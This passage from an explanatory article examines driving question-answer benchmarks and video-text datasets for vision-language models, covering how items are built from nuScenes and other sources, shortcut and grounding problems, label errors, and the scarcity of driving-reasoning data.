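# Testing whether vision-language models understand driving scenes: question-answer benchmarks, video-text datasets and the shortage of reasoning data

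## What these benchmarks are and what a score could show

A driving question-answer benchmark is a set of questions about recorded road scenes, each with a reference answer. Researchers use it to test whether a vision-language model (VLM) understands what a car's cameras show. VLMs take in images or video together with text and produce text. Some papers call them multimodal large language models. Developers are building VLMs into driving systems to describe scenes, explain decisions and plan a path, and benchmark scores are the usual evidence that these models understand the road.

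### From camera images to an answer

The usual design has three parts, as Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, describe it. A vision encoder turns each image into numerical features. A connector converts those features into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then receives the converted image and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

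$$p(w_o \mid w_V, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, w_V, w_T)$$

Here $w_V$ stands for the image, $w_T$ for the question and $w_o$ for an answer of $L$ tokens. The probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written, but the image may have little effect. Given a blank image, the model can still produce a fluent answer from the question's wording and what it learned in training about which answers usually follow such wording.

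That training starts with captioned images and goes on to questions with example answers. For a driving model, many of the questions are about roads. In the second training stage described in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), 64.3% of the data was image-and-text material about driving and 26.0% was general-purpose. Some of the driving material came from public datasets, and the developers left out the test portions of those datasets to avoid training on test questions.

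Conventional driving systems split their work into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. According to *Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), these systems struggle with complex, fast-changing surroundings, with explaining their decisions and with following instructions. Perception modules typically recognise a fixed list of object classes. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what falls outside such a list, including a construction zone with improvised signs, a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb, and a passenger who says "stop here by the person" when several actions would fit. A vision-language model, which has learned from a great deal of text and many images, might handle these without a special rule for each. It could also let passengers check the car's perception by asking about its surroundings.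 Some developers build vision-language-action models (VLAs), which output a driving action or a planned path as well as text.

### What the test items look like

In driving visual question answering (driving VQA), an item consists of camera images, a question and a reference answer. One question in *NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is "Are there any moving pedestrians in front of the stopped bus?" The answer is one word, but to reach it properly, the model has to find the bus, check that it has stopped, find the people in front of it and tell whether any of them is moving, which may take more than one frame.

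Other questions require the model to choose an option, give a number or write a sentence. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several of these formats, including multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests and distance estimates. Random guessing gets about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right and about a quarter of four-option questions, so a percentage score means little unless the reader knows the question format.

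A video-text dataset pairs driving clips with written descriptions, explanations or reasoning. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such dataset, BDD-X, whose clips last about 40 seconds. Annotators marked where each action began and ended, then wrote what the driver did and, in a separate box, why. One entry has the description "The car is moving into the left lane" and the justification "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The annotators were onlookers whom the researchers had asked to imagine themselves as driving instructors, so the reasons they wrote are plausible but may differ from the driver's own.

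### nuScenes and the tests built on it

Much of the testing uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives made by the self-driving company nuTonomy, now Motional (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Drivers took two cars through Boston and Singapore, where traffic keeps to opposite sides of the road. Each car carried six cameras that together covered every direction, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The team hand-picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from about 15 hours of driving, favouring busy junctions, construction sites, rare objects such as ambulances, and people crossing where they should not.

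Annotators labelled two moments, or keyframes, in every second of the recordings. In each keyframe, they drew three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes and noted each object's visibility, activity and pose. The 40,000 keyframes contain 1.4 million boxes, with an average of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles per keyframe. People writing questions about road scenes can start from these labels instead of from raw video.

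The dataset's characteristics also affect the questions. Annotators kept a box only if at least one lidar or radar point fell inside it. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuScenes Revisited* that some boxes therefore mark objects the cameras do not show. The training and test scenes also come from the same districts. Fong and colleagues cite a finding that more than 80% of validation and test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, so a model trained on nuScenes may be tested on streets that were in its training data. They consider this overlap acceptable for a robotaxi that works in a fixed area, but not for tests of mapping.

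*FrustumFormer* (2023) gives the official nuScenes split as 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Motional has not published the boxes for the test scenes, so people who need labels to write questions have 850 scenes to work with. A benchmark can therefore have many questions but cover few drives. The test portion of DriveAnswer, a benchmark from *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026), has 2,991 questions on 38 nuScenes scenes, or about 79 per 20-second scene.

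Recordings also limit how one can test driving itself. In open-loop testing, the evaluator compares the model's plan with what the human driver did, and the plan doesn't affect the recording. In closed-loop testing, the car follows the model's plan, usually in a simulator, so the plan changes what the cameras show next. nuScenes by itself supports only open-loop testing.

The history covered here begins in 2018 with BDD-X, which contains 6,984 videos, 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions with explanations. A year later, Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues (2019), in *Talk2Car*, added 11,959 passenger commands to nuScenes videos, such as "Turn around and park in front of that vehicle in the shade". Models had to find the vehicle but were not tested on parking. Many question-answer sets followed from 2023 on, with nuScenes-QA, LingoQA and DriveLM among the best known. *A Survey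 of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) covers these sets up to a spatial-reasoning set from December 2025, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls question-answer labels a dominant way of extending driving datasets. Researchers still use the early sets, although the models first tested on them are outdated. *Think Before You Drive* (2025) reports results on Talk2Car, and *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses 16,392 explanations from BDD-X.

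### Four claims behind one score

People take a good score on such a test as support for four different claims:

- The answer is right, in that it matches the reference.
- The answer is right because of the image. With another image, or none, the model would have answered differently.
- The model found the evidence for its answer and would notice if that evidence were missing.
- The model drives by what it understood.

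One scene shows how much these differ. A van is stopped at the kerb just before a crossing, and a pedestrian is stepping out from behind it. The front camera shows only the pedestrian's head and one shoulder. The question is whether there is a pedestrian next to the van, and the reference answer is "yes".

A model that replies "yes" earns the point, but even this modest success depends on the label. If the van had hidden the pedestrian completely from the cameras while a few lidar points still landed on a leg, the reference answer could still be "yes", and a model that correctly answered that nobody was visible would lose the point. Test makers can use the visibility labels in nuScenes to leave such cases out. Caesar and colleagues did something similar when they trained one of their camera-based detectors, dropping every object less than 40% visible. The same cut might well remove the pedestrian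 with the visible shoulder too, and half-hidden people are among those a car most needs to detect.

The model may have answered "yes" without using the image. If questions about pedestrians near parked vans nearly always had the answer "yes" in the training data, the model could have learned that pattern instead. A pattern in the questions or labels that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested is called a shortcut. The standard check is a blind baseline, the score the same model gets on the same questions with the images removed. In tests on DriveBench, an earlier driving benchmark, models still gave plausible answers without the images.

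Total accuracy hides habits of this kind. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. Two of them, PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B, each answered 66.7% correctly. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the true answer was "yes" (67.8%) or "no" (65.8%), but SmolVLM got 85.8% right when the answer was "no" and only 43.8% when it was "yes". A lean towards "no" does not prove that a model ignores the picture, but in the van example it means missing a pedestrian. These results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, but models of any size can have the same total accuracy and different habits.

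A model may stop answering "yes" when the picture is blank but rely on the crossing and the van, which often appear with pedestrians, rather than on the head and shoulder. Such a model would still answer "yes" if someone painted the pedestrian out. A blind baseline cannot expose this, because the answer does depend on the image. The model lacks visual grounding, which means basing the answer on the part of the image that supports it.

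Grounding alone is not enough. A single frame can clearly show a person's shoulder without showing whether the person is walking or standing still. A model asked about the movement could mark the right spot and still have no basis for an answer, in which case it should decline to answer, or abstain. Nguyen and colleagues designed their benchmark to test this. Each question comes in two versions, one with all the camera views and moments needed to support the answer and one with at least one of these withheld. The fact about the scene is the same in both, but in the second the correct response is to abstain.

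On the six question types in the main test, the strongest model without special training answered 67.31% correctly when it had the full evidence. Only 21.55% of the paired questions met the full standard, which requires a correct answer with the evidence, abstention without it, and the correct location of every required object. The strictness of the standard explains part of the drop, since a model can fail a pair by drawing one box badly. Even so, a reader could not infer the lower figure from the 67.31% alone.

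It is often sensible for a driver to act on a guess. A careful driver slows down for a van beside a crossing even with nobody in sight, because the van might be hiding a pedestrian. But slowing down is a decision under uncertainty, whereas "yes, there is a pedestrian" is a report of fact. A test that gives credit for that answer when it is only a guess confuses the two. Nguyen and colleagues evaluate questions about driving decisions separately from questions about the scene.

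A model that correctly marks the shoulder, abstains when the van hides the pedestrian completely, and states that the car should brake could still plan a path that holds the same speed, because its answers and its path are separate outputs. Greer and colleagues observe that question-answering and scene-description benchmarks do not test whether a car would brake, yield or wait as a result. In one of their experiments, they gave a path planner a vision-language model's overall summary of the scene, and the planner's paths did not become more accurate.

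Kim and colleagues had already made a related distinction in 2018, between explanations that reflect the processes inside the system that produced an action and rationalisations that justify the action afterwards. They acknowledged that the human-written reference texts in BDD-X were often rationalisations. A model can therefore score well on BDD-X by writing what an onlooker would write, regardless of what caused the car's action.

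A model can also produce a good plan without understanding the scene. If the human driver in the recording was already braking for the pedestrian, the model can infer the right plan from the car's falling speed. Many tests supply such ego-state priors, which are text descriptions of the speed, past path and route of the ego vehicle (the car carrying the cameras). Fong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a planner using only the car's own past and present motion beat planners that used cameras, lidar or maps in open-loop tests on nuScenes. They want the field to move to closed-loop simulation, where a plan that doesn't account for the pedestrian can end in a collision.

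## Turning recorded drives into questions and answers

Benchmark builders make driving questions in four main ways. They fill templates from existing labels, have people write about short clips, link questions into chains that end in a driving decision, or take questions from driving-theory tests. The method largely determines what the questions can be about and which mistakes get into them.

Each method would produce a different item from the following scene. At a crossroads in a country where traffic keeps right, the ego vehicle has a green light and is slowing down to turn right. An oncoming bus has stopped in the middle of the junction with its left indicator blinking, because its driver is waiting to turn into the same side road. A pedestrian is crossing that side road, slightly nearer to the ego vehicle than the bus is.

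### Filling templates from labels

Qian and colleagues had a program write the questions in nuScenes-QA. For each nuScenes keyframe, the program builds a scene graph. Its nodes are the labelled objects, with their class and state, and its edges are the spatial relations between them. The nuScenes labels contain no such relations, so the program works them out from the 3D boxes, viewed from above. It takes the angle between the ego vehicle's forward direction $V_{ego}$ and the line from the centre of one box, $B_2$, to the centre of another, $B_1$:

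$$\theta = \cos^{-1} \frac{(B_1 - B_2) \cdot V_{ego}}{\|B_1 - B_2\| \, \|V_{ego}\|}$$

If the angle is within 30 degrees of straight ahead, the first object is in front of the second. From 30 to 90 degrees it is to the front left or front right, from 90 to 150 degrees to the back left or back right, and beyond 150 degrees it is behind. An arccosine is the same for left and right, so the sign has to come from a separate step. Qian and colleagues also define $V_{ego}$ as the car's velocity, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car's heading would have to come from its recorded pose.

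The team wrote 66 templates with slots for objects, states and relations. They cover five types of question: whether something exists, how many there are, what an object is, what state it is in, and how two objects compare. The program tries out values for the slots and reads each answer off the graph. For the crossroads, it could produce the question "What is the status of the pedestrian to the back right of the stopped bus?", with the answer "moving". This is a one-hop question, because it takes one spatial step from the bus to the pedestrian, and none of the templates goes further than that.

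More rules then remove questions about objects that are not in the scene, odd phrases such as "standing cars" and "parked pedestrians", and counts above ten.

The method takes little effort at any scale, and a builder can trace every answer back to a label. But a program can generate questions only about what the labels cover. The nuScenes labels include neither the bus's indicator nor the colour of the traffic light, so no template can produce a question about why the bus is waiting.

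The phrase "back right" in the example can also mislead. The program measures every direction from the ego vehicle's heading, which reverses the usual meaning for any oncoming vehicle. The bus is facing the ego vehicle, so in ordinary English the pedestrian is to the *front left* of the bus. A model that interprets directions in the ordinary way can therefore lose points.

Models can guess many answers from the wording of the questions. Among Qian and colleagues' 2023 models, one trained on the questions alone got 53.4% right, the best one using cameras and lidar got 60.4%, and one given the true object labels instead of sensor data got 84.3%.

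### Asking people to write about clips

*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses four-second clips from the self-driving company Wayve. For each clip, the model gets five frames from a single front camera. The dataset has about 420,000 question-answer pairs, but people wrote only the test set directly.

For the test set, in-house annotators wrote 500 questions about 100 clips. More than 20 people supplied the answers, with two people answering each question. The team then checked the answers for mistakes and disagreements. Where it found any, it collected two more answers and kept the meaning that the majority shared, while preserving differences in wording. Each question ended up with two correct answers in different words.

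At the crossroads, an annotator might ask "Why are you slowing down?" One person might answer "A pedestrian is crossing the road I'm turning into" and another "To let the person get across before I turn right". An annotator could also ask about the indicator, the light or the bus driver's intentions, which a template can't cover.

The training questions came about differently. For one part, called Action, Wayve's driving operators labelled events with short notes such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". The language model GPT-3.5 turned the notes, along with data such as speed and detected traffic lights, into questions and answers. For the other part, Scenery, annotators described three half-hour drives second by second under about 15 headings, and GPT-4 wrote some 43 questions per clip from their descriptions. (Marcu and colleagues give two sizes for the Action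 part, 167,774 and about 267,800 pairs. Only the larger one fits the total.)

Writing questions and answers by hand is slow, so the test set has only 100 clips, which add up to less than seven minutes of driving. Its answers about reasons are also interpretations, much like the explanations in BDD-X. Because the answers are free text, Marcu and colleagues trained a small classifier called Lingo-Judge to decide whether a differently worded answer is right.

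### Linking questions into a chain

A driver at the crossroads notices the pedestrian, expects them to keep walking and therefore slows down. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides questions that follow these steps and records how they depend on one another. The questions about one frame form a directed acyclic graph $G = (V, E)$. Each node $v = (q, a)$ in $V$ is a question with its answer, and each edge in $E$ leads from one question to another whose answer depends on it. No path along the edges returns to the question where it started.

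For the pedestrian at the crossroads, tagged as object c2, the chain could look like this:

- Perception: What is c2 doing? Walking across the side road.
- Prediction: Will c2 be in the ego vehicle's path? Yes.
- Planning: What should the ego vehicle do about c2? Slow down and let them cross.
- Behaviour: How will the ego vehicle move? Slowly, steering to the right.

Only the behaviour answer comes directly from the recording. A program sorts the path the car took into one of five speed categories and one of five steering categories. Other edges connect objects, so that what the bus will do next, for example, depends partly on the pedestrian.

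To make the nuScenes part of DriveLM, annotators with driving experience watched each clip and picked frames that were informative or hinted at a coming change. They marked the objects that mattered for driving, then worked through question templates designed by five experts, skipping any that didn't fit. Programs answered some of the factual questions from existing labels. Inspectors checked a tenth of the items in each batch of eight clips, and the annotators redid the whole batch if too many were wrong. The annotators worked in Chinese. A glossary and GPT-3.5 provided the English translations, and people corrected the ones from GPT-3.5.

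The resulting dataset averages 91 questions per frame. If a model plans badly, the chain of questions can help a tester find out whether the model missed the pedestrian, misjudged where they were going or drew the wrong conclusion. The tester has to decide which earlier answers the model sees. Supplying the correct ones lets it answer later questions from text. If it has to rely on its own answers, one early mistake can make the later ones wrong too. Sima and colleagues found that linking the questions did not improve their model's answers much, and they list weak logical dependencies in the data as one possible reason.

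They also built a version in the driving simulator CARLA, with about 1.6 million questions. A rule-based driver called PDM-Lite drives the car, and the program that generates the questions has access to which of the driver's rules was active at each moment. Answers about why the car braked therefore give the real cause, which someone writing about a recorded drive cannot guarantee. The drawback is that both the images and the driver are artificial.

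Later projects have added to DriveLM's items, among them *ReasonDrive* (2025), in which GPT-4o wrote reasoning to connect each question with its known answer.

### Taking questions from theory tests

At the crossroads, the bus driver has to give way to the ego vehicle, and both have to give way to the pedestrian. Theory tests are full of such rules. Corbière, Roburin and colleagues (2025), in *DrivingVQA*, collected multiple-choice questions from free websites where people in France practise for the theory exam. The questions come with real photographs and explanations by experts, so this method doesn't start from recorded drives at all. To use it on the crossroads, a builder would need someone who knows the rules to write an item in the same style:

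"I am turning right. (A) I may go before the bus. (B) I wait for the bus. (C) I give way to the pedestrian. (D) The pedestrian has to wait for me." A and C are correct.

As in the exam, a model gets the point only if it selects every correct option and no others. This makes guessing harder; random selection scored 19.8%.

Many exam questions test only knowledge of the rules and can be answered without the photograph. Corbière and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find and remove these, then checked the removed items by hand and restored any that did need the image. This left 3,931 items. Because the manual review covered only the removed items, it could not catch questions that remained in the set but didn't need the image. GPT-4o still scored 33.1% without the photographs, compared with 59.1% with them. The answer options probably explain part of the score without photographs, since an option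 such as "I give way to the pedestrian" implies that there may be a pedestrian.

GPT-4o-mini also translated the questions into English, and people corrected the translations in the test portion. For each photograph, people checked and completed a machine-generated list of the objects relevant to the answer, with a box around each object.

Six people answered 240 of the test questions under exam-like time limits and scored 71.7% on average, below the real exam's pass mark of 87.5%. Corbière and colleagues attribute the gap to the filtering, which kept questions that need the image, and say these tend to be the hardest. A model that scores 75% would beat this group's average, but that score would not show that it could pass the real exam.

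Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) couldn't copy American tests for *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* because the commercial ones are closed. Instead, they had GPT-4o write new questions from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 states and Washington, DC. Over several rounds, people checked the questions against the handbooks and discarded ambiguous ones, leaving about 26,000. These have no images, so they test knowledge of the rules but not visual understanding.

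The visual part of their benchmark, DriveQA, comes mostly from the CARLA simulator. The team added models of 220 American road signs and placed vehicles at random on the arms of junctions, in different colours so that a question could refer to "the red car". They could then show the same sign or junction at night, in rain or from above. They also annotated 1,303 real street photographs from the Mapillary collection. Each image is a still, so a question cannot depend on which vehicle reached the junction first unless the text gives the order of arrival. The visual part also leaves out emergency vehicles.

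| Dataset | What the model sees | Size | Where the answers come from | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-QA, by Qian and colleagues | Six cameras and lidar, with earlier frames if wanted | 459,941 questions on 34,149 keyframes (83,337 questions for testing) | A program that reads labels | Rules did the filtering |
| LingoQA, by Marcu and colleagues | Five front-camera frames over 4 seconds | About 420,000 pairs on 28,000 clips (500 questions for testing) | People for the test set, language models with human notes for training | All test answers |
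| DriveLM (nuScenes part), by Sima and colleagues | Six cameras at one moment | About 443,000 questions on 4,871 frames (799 frames for validation) | Mostly people | A tenth of each batch |
| DrivingVQA, by Corbière and colleagues | One photograph | 3,931 items (789 for testing) | Practice sites for the French exam | Object boxes and the test set's translations |
| DriveQA (visual part), by Wei and colleagues | One image, usually simulated | About 448,000 questions on 68,000 images | Mostly programs with full knowledge of the simulated scene | The annotation of real photographs |

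The 83,337 test questions in nuScenes-QA come from just 150 drives, or more than 550 questions per drive.

### What a builder has to decide

Every dataset builder has to choose how many frames the model sees. A single image requires few resources, works with any model and matches the format of a theory test. Sima and colleagues add that driving models with access to past frames do not always drive better, because they can confuse what happened before an action with what caused it. But a question-answer test without past frames loses a lot of information. On LingoQA, people scored 96.6% with all five frames and 81.8% with one. With a single frame, they mistook parked cars for cars in traffic, missed changes of traffic lights and misjudged speeds. Marcu and colleagues' own model lost only 3.8 points when it got one frame instead of five, which suggests that it made little use of movement.

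With more cameras, question writers can ask about what is beside and behind the car. With only a front camera, they can ask such questions only when a mirror is in the picture, as in some of the French exam photographs. Six cameras also produce six times as many images to process, and question writers have to make clear which view each question is about.

The next choice is how to refer to an object. nuScenes-QA uses descriptions, such as "the stopped bus". These read naturally, but the model can learn from them that there is a bus and that it has stopped. They are also ambiguous when two objects fit the description. DriveLM uses a tag with the name of the camera and the pixel coordinates of the object's centre. The model can learn from this too, because the camera's name shows roughly where the object is and the presence of a tag shows that an annotator considered the object important.

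Coordinates add a difficulty that has little to do with driving, because the model has to match numbers to a place in the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), who built DriveBench from DriveLM, found that GPT-4o picked the wrong DriveLM object when vehicles overlapped. One question involved two objects whose centres were 10 pixels apart in each direction. A box gives the object's size as well as its position, but it leaves the model with even less searching to do than a point does.

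Corbière and colleagues measured how much such help improves a model's score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their exam questions and had it explain its reasoning before answering. It scored 55.5% without help and 58.7% when the question named the relevant objects. Adding the coordinates of the objects' boxes raised the score to 59.1%, a gain within the variation between training runs. Adding cropped pictures of the objects instead raised it to 60.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing what to look for. A test that points out the pedestrian is easier than one in which the model has to notice the pedestrian unprompted, as a driver must.

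Multiple choice makes scoring simple and repeatable, but the options suggest answers, and a test with implausible wrong options is easy. When Wei and colleagues replaced the wrong options in their sign questions with signs of the same category, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.4%. Free-text questions don't suggest answers and allow ones nobody thought of, but the responses are much harder to grade. One-word answers, as in nuScenes-QA, avoid both problems but leave out reasons.

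Finally, the builder must decide how many items people will check. Checking a tenth of a batch is a good way to find a careless annotator, but it finds only about a tenth of the scattered errors. A sensible compromise is to check every test item but only a sample of the training data, since one wrong answer among 500 test questions moves a score by 0.2 points, while one among 400,000 training questions hardly matters. The checkers should see exactly the input the model will get, because a person who has watched the whole clip or read the label will easily overlook that a single frame doesn't contain the answer.

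### How items go wrong

Some reference answers are wrong or make no sense. DriveLM includes a question about which object the driver should notice first and what state it is in. Sima and colleagues print a sample answer that includes the words "the state of it is traffic sign". The question has six parts, and an annotator filling in the same form for frame after frame can write such a sentence without noticing the mistake.

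Ambiguity is hard to spot because each reading seems fine by itself. One LingoQA question asks whether any vehicle has stopped at the zebra crossing, and the reference answer is that there is no zebra crossing. A model replied that no vehicles had stopped at the zebra crossing. Marcu and colleagues count this as wrong because it implies that a crossing exists, but plenty of people would accept it. The word "stopped" is also ambiguous. A bus at a crossroads can be stopped without being parked, and in a still image, a row of cars at a red light can look just like parked cars.

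Questions that need past frames are a particular problem in DriveLM because the annotators saw whole clips, while the model sees only one moment. Xie and colleagues found cars labelled "turn left" or "turn right" whose turning showed only in a faint indicator light or in how they moved over time. GPT-4o answered "going ahead" for these cars. Wrong answers to such questions don't measure how well a model reads an image.

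"Going ahead" is also the best guess in general. In DriveLM's questions about the ego vehicle's next movement, 78.6% of the answers are "going straight", even though Sima and colleagues picked frames where the car's intention changes. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers for DriveBench. To remove unanswerable items, they favoured those that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, reasoning that the image must then contain enough evidence. They also kept some that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer. This was practical, but it makes the test depend on what one 2024 model could interpret. The filter can remove hard but fair items along with the impossible ones, and those hard items are the ones that would distinguish between today's much stronger models. Having people answer from the single frame would have been a better filter.

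An item can also be correct but not worth asking. One DriveLM question requires the corners of boxes around traffic signs, with reference values to a hundredth of a pixel. Another item is as broad as "Please describe the current scene", and one reference answer for it mentions two moving cars behind and two barriers in front. A model that described the weather and the road layout instead would be correct but would not match that answer.

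### The Qwen-Drive team's objections and a possible reply

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (August 2026) raises three objections to existing driving benchmarks when explaining its choice of benchmarks for its own model. First, label quality is uneven, and many reference answers do not follow from the images alone. Second, scores based on text similarity reward matching the reference's wording, so they measure how closely a model fits the training data rather than whether its answer is right. Third, many questions are either too detailed, such as asking for the exact number of pedestrians nearby, or too general, such as asking for an open description of the scene.

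The team gives no figures for how common these faults are, and it was choosing tests for a model it wanted to present well. Still, the first objection fits what Xie and colleagues found in DriveLM. The team also had a language model rewrite 5.53 million items from 24 public datasets in a common format, and kept only 3.09 million (55.9%). The 44% loss is not evidence for that objection or an error rate for the datasets, because the filter compared each rewritten answer with the original label, not with the image. It could reject an item because the rewriting had changed its meaning, and it would pass a wrong label that the rewriting had preserved.

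The datasets' builders could answer that testers left out some of the missing evidence. Qian and colleagues designed nuScenes-QA for cameras and lidar together, with earlier frames available. If a tester gives a vision-language model only six still images and the model can't tell whether a distant pedestrian is moving, the tester is at fault. This defence doesn't work for DriveLM, because Sima and colleagues chose single frames themselves.

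They could reply to the second objection that scoring is separate from the questions, so anyone can replace a bad scoring method without changing the questions. nuScenes-QA has never depended on text similarity, since its answers are single words or numbers. Sima and colleagues already used ChatGPT to grade answers alongside a similarity score, and Marcu and colleagues built Lingo-Judge because they shared the objection.

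The third is the hardest to settle. A builder can defend counting questions because they have one checkable answer and show whether a model overlooks people. But in Qian and colleagues' tests, even models given the true label of every object got at most 57.5% of the counts right, so a wrong count may reflect poor counting more than missed objects. LingoQA, the only one of the five datasets described here that the Qwen-Drive team reserved for testing, also has counting questions, such as "How many cyclists can you see?"

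Sima and colleagues admit that they cannot recommend a detailed procedure for choosing questions. Their own results partly support the critics, because questions about prediction and planning helped their model's driving decisions more than perception questions did. One workable rule is to ask whether a different answer would change what a careful driver does. At the crossroads, a careful driver would act differently if someone were still on the crossing, but not if six people rather than five were standing on the far pavement.

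## Why driving-reasoning data are scarce and what machine-made data add

Recordings of driving are plentiful, but few come with written reasons for what the driver did. NVIDIA has trained a driving model on 80,000 hours of recordings, whereas LingoQA's hand-written test set covers less than seven minutes. Dataset builders have therefore turned to language models and other programs to supply the reasons. These programs can produce millions of explanations, but nobody asked the drivers why they acted as they did, so an explanation can fit the recording and still be wrong.

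### Where the shortage comes from

Most driving contains nothing for an annotator to explain. Oh and Lee (2026) found in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* that the human driver's path went 0.8 metres or more to the side in only 1,244 (24%) of 5,119 nuScenes samples. In the rest, the car went more or less straight ahead, even though the makers of nuScenes hand-picked interesting scenes.

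When something does happen, the recording contains the driver's action but not the reason for it. At the crossroads from the previous section, the ego vehicle slows as it nears the side road. The driver may be slowing for the pedestrian, for the bend, or because the bus might move, and any of these could produce much the same speed curve. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *OmniDrive* that recorded expert driving shows one safe path and little of the decision process behind it.

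The labels that come with public recordings often lack the information needed to test driving reasoning. The nuScenes labels, for example, leave out the colour of traffic lights, so Wang, Yu and colleagues had to combine them with lane and road-element labels from a second dataset, OpenLane-V2, to test whether a path would run a red light.

People can write the reasoning missing from driving datasets, but only slowly, and the companies with the most driving data keep most of it private. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 model was trained on 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million written reasoning traces. By comparison, NVIDIA's public PhysicalAI-AV dataset has 156,000 clips, or about 900 hours.

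New benchmarks therefore tend to relabel existing driving recordings, which adds variety to the questions but not to the events on the road. The Qwen team gathered 24 public driving datasets with text, and at least five of them (Talk2Car, nuScenes-QA, nuScenes-MQA, DriveLM and OmniDrive) use nuScenes. For its planning data, the team drew 890,000 samples from 2,500 clips of NAVSIM and OpenScene, an average of 356 per clip. Both of those datasets derive from nuPlan.

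### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that a child runs into the road from behind a parked van once in every 50,000 km of driving. The rate is invented, but it shows how quickly data run out. To collect 100 cases, a fleet would on average have to drive

$$100 \times 50{,}000 \text{ km} = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ km}.$$

Driving about 5 million km at an average of 30 km/h takes about 167,000 hours, twice the hours of driving used for Alpamayo-1.5. Because the number of events varies by chance, a team that wants a 95% probability of recording at least 100 events has to plan for about 5.85 million km, assuming the events are independent.

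The table applies the same rate and speed to four real collections. One is the 3,847 hours of internet video that Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) assembled for *ScenePilot-4K*.

| Collection | Hours | Distance at 30 km/h | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 | 165 km | 0.003 |
| PhysicalAI-AV | about 900 | 27,000 km | 0.5 |
| ScenePilot-4K | 3,847 | 115,000 km | 2.3 |
| Driving behind Alpamayo-1.5 (private) | 80,000 | 2.4 million km | 48 |

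Even 100 cases yield only a small test set. If the builder divides them as nuScenes divides its scenes, 70 go to training, 15 to validation and 15 to testing. A model that gets 12 of the 15 right scores 80%, but with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. If reviewers then discard a fifth of the cases because the child never appears on camera, 12 test cases remain. To get 100 test cases under the same split, the fleet would need to record 667 cases, which would take about 33 million km of driving.

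The builder could reasonably put all 100 cases into the test because the event is so rare. The training data would then have to come from elsewhere, and many other events are just as rare.

### Reasons written from the recorded path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model and the Chain of Causation dataset the team built to train it. The team found several faults in earlier reasoning data. Some explanations advise caution without naming a specific action. Others cite irrelevant details, such as sunny weather, or events that happened after the decision, because the labeller had seen the whole clip. In one example, the car goes straight despite a navigation command to turn left. The explanation cites construction cones and a digger, and includes the guess that the command "might be for a later point".

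The new procedure is meant to prevent this. Rule-based programs pick out 20-second clips in which the driver clearly makes a decision, such as stopping for a light or steering around an obstacle. The keyframe, the moment to explain, is usually half a second before the car starts to respond. An annotator first looks only at the two seconds before the keyframe and lists what could matter for driving.

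The annotator then sees the next six seconds. If the driving was illegal or unsafe, the annotator removes the clip. Otherwise, the annotator picks the driver's first decision from fixed lists of seven speed options and eight steering options. The written reason may cite only the evidence already listed, the route and the traffic rules.

At the crossroads, the annotator would list the pedestrian, the bus and the planned turn, but could choose only one of "yield" and "adjust speed for a turn". If the driver was slowing for both reasons, or would have slowed just as much on an empty road, the label records a guess as a definite cause.

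A second annotator checks every item, and experienced auditors re-examine 10 to 20% of them. They send back circular reasons, wrongly attributed causes and reasons that leave out a necessary condition. If nothing in the first two seconds explains the decision, the annotator can mark the cause as unobserved instead of inventing one.

Human-verified labels make up about a tenth of the data. For the rest, a program finds the moments when the car's motion changes, and GPT-5 writes the labels. GPT-5 receives the full eight seconds of video and the recorded path. It is instructed to take evidence from the first two seconds and to use the other six only to determine what the driver decided.

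The team also used GPT-5 to grade the labels for 2,000 samples, using true-or-false questions about whether the decision was right, whether the causes were present and whether they led to the decision. Its verdicts agreed with people's 92% of the time. On cause and effect, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones. This is a relative gain that could mean a rise from 30% to 70%, or from 15% to 35%, so it doesn't show how many labels are right. GPT-5 may also grade its own mistakes too leniently.

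NVIDIA reports that the resulting model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The finished model had also gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning, good paths and agreement between the two, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasoning data.

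### When the labelling model knows the outcome

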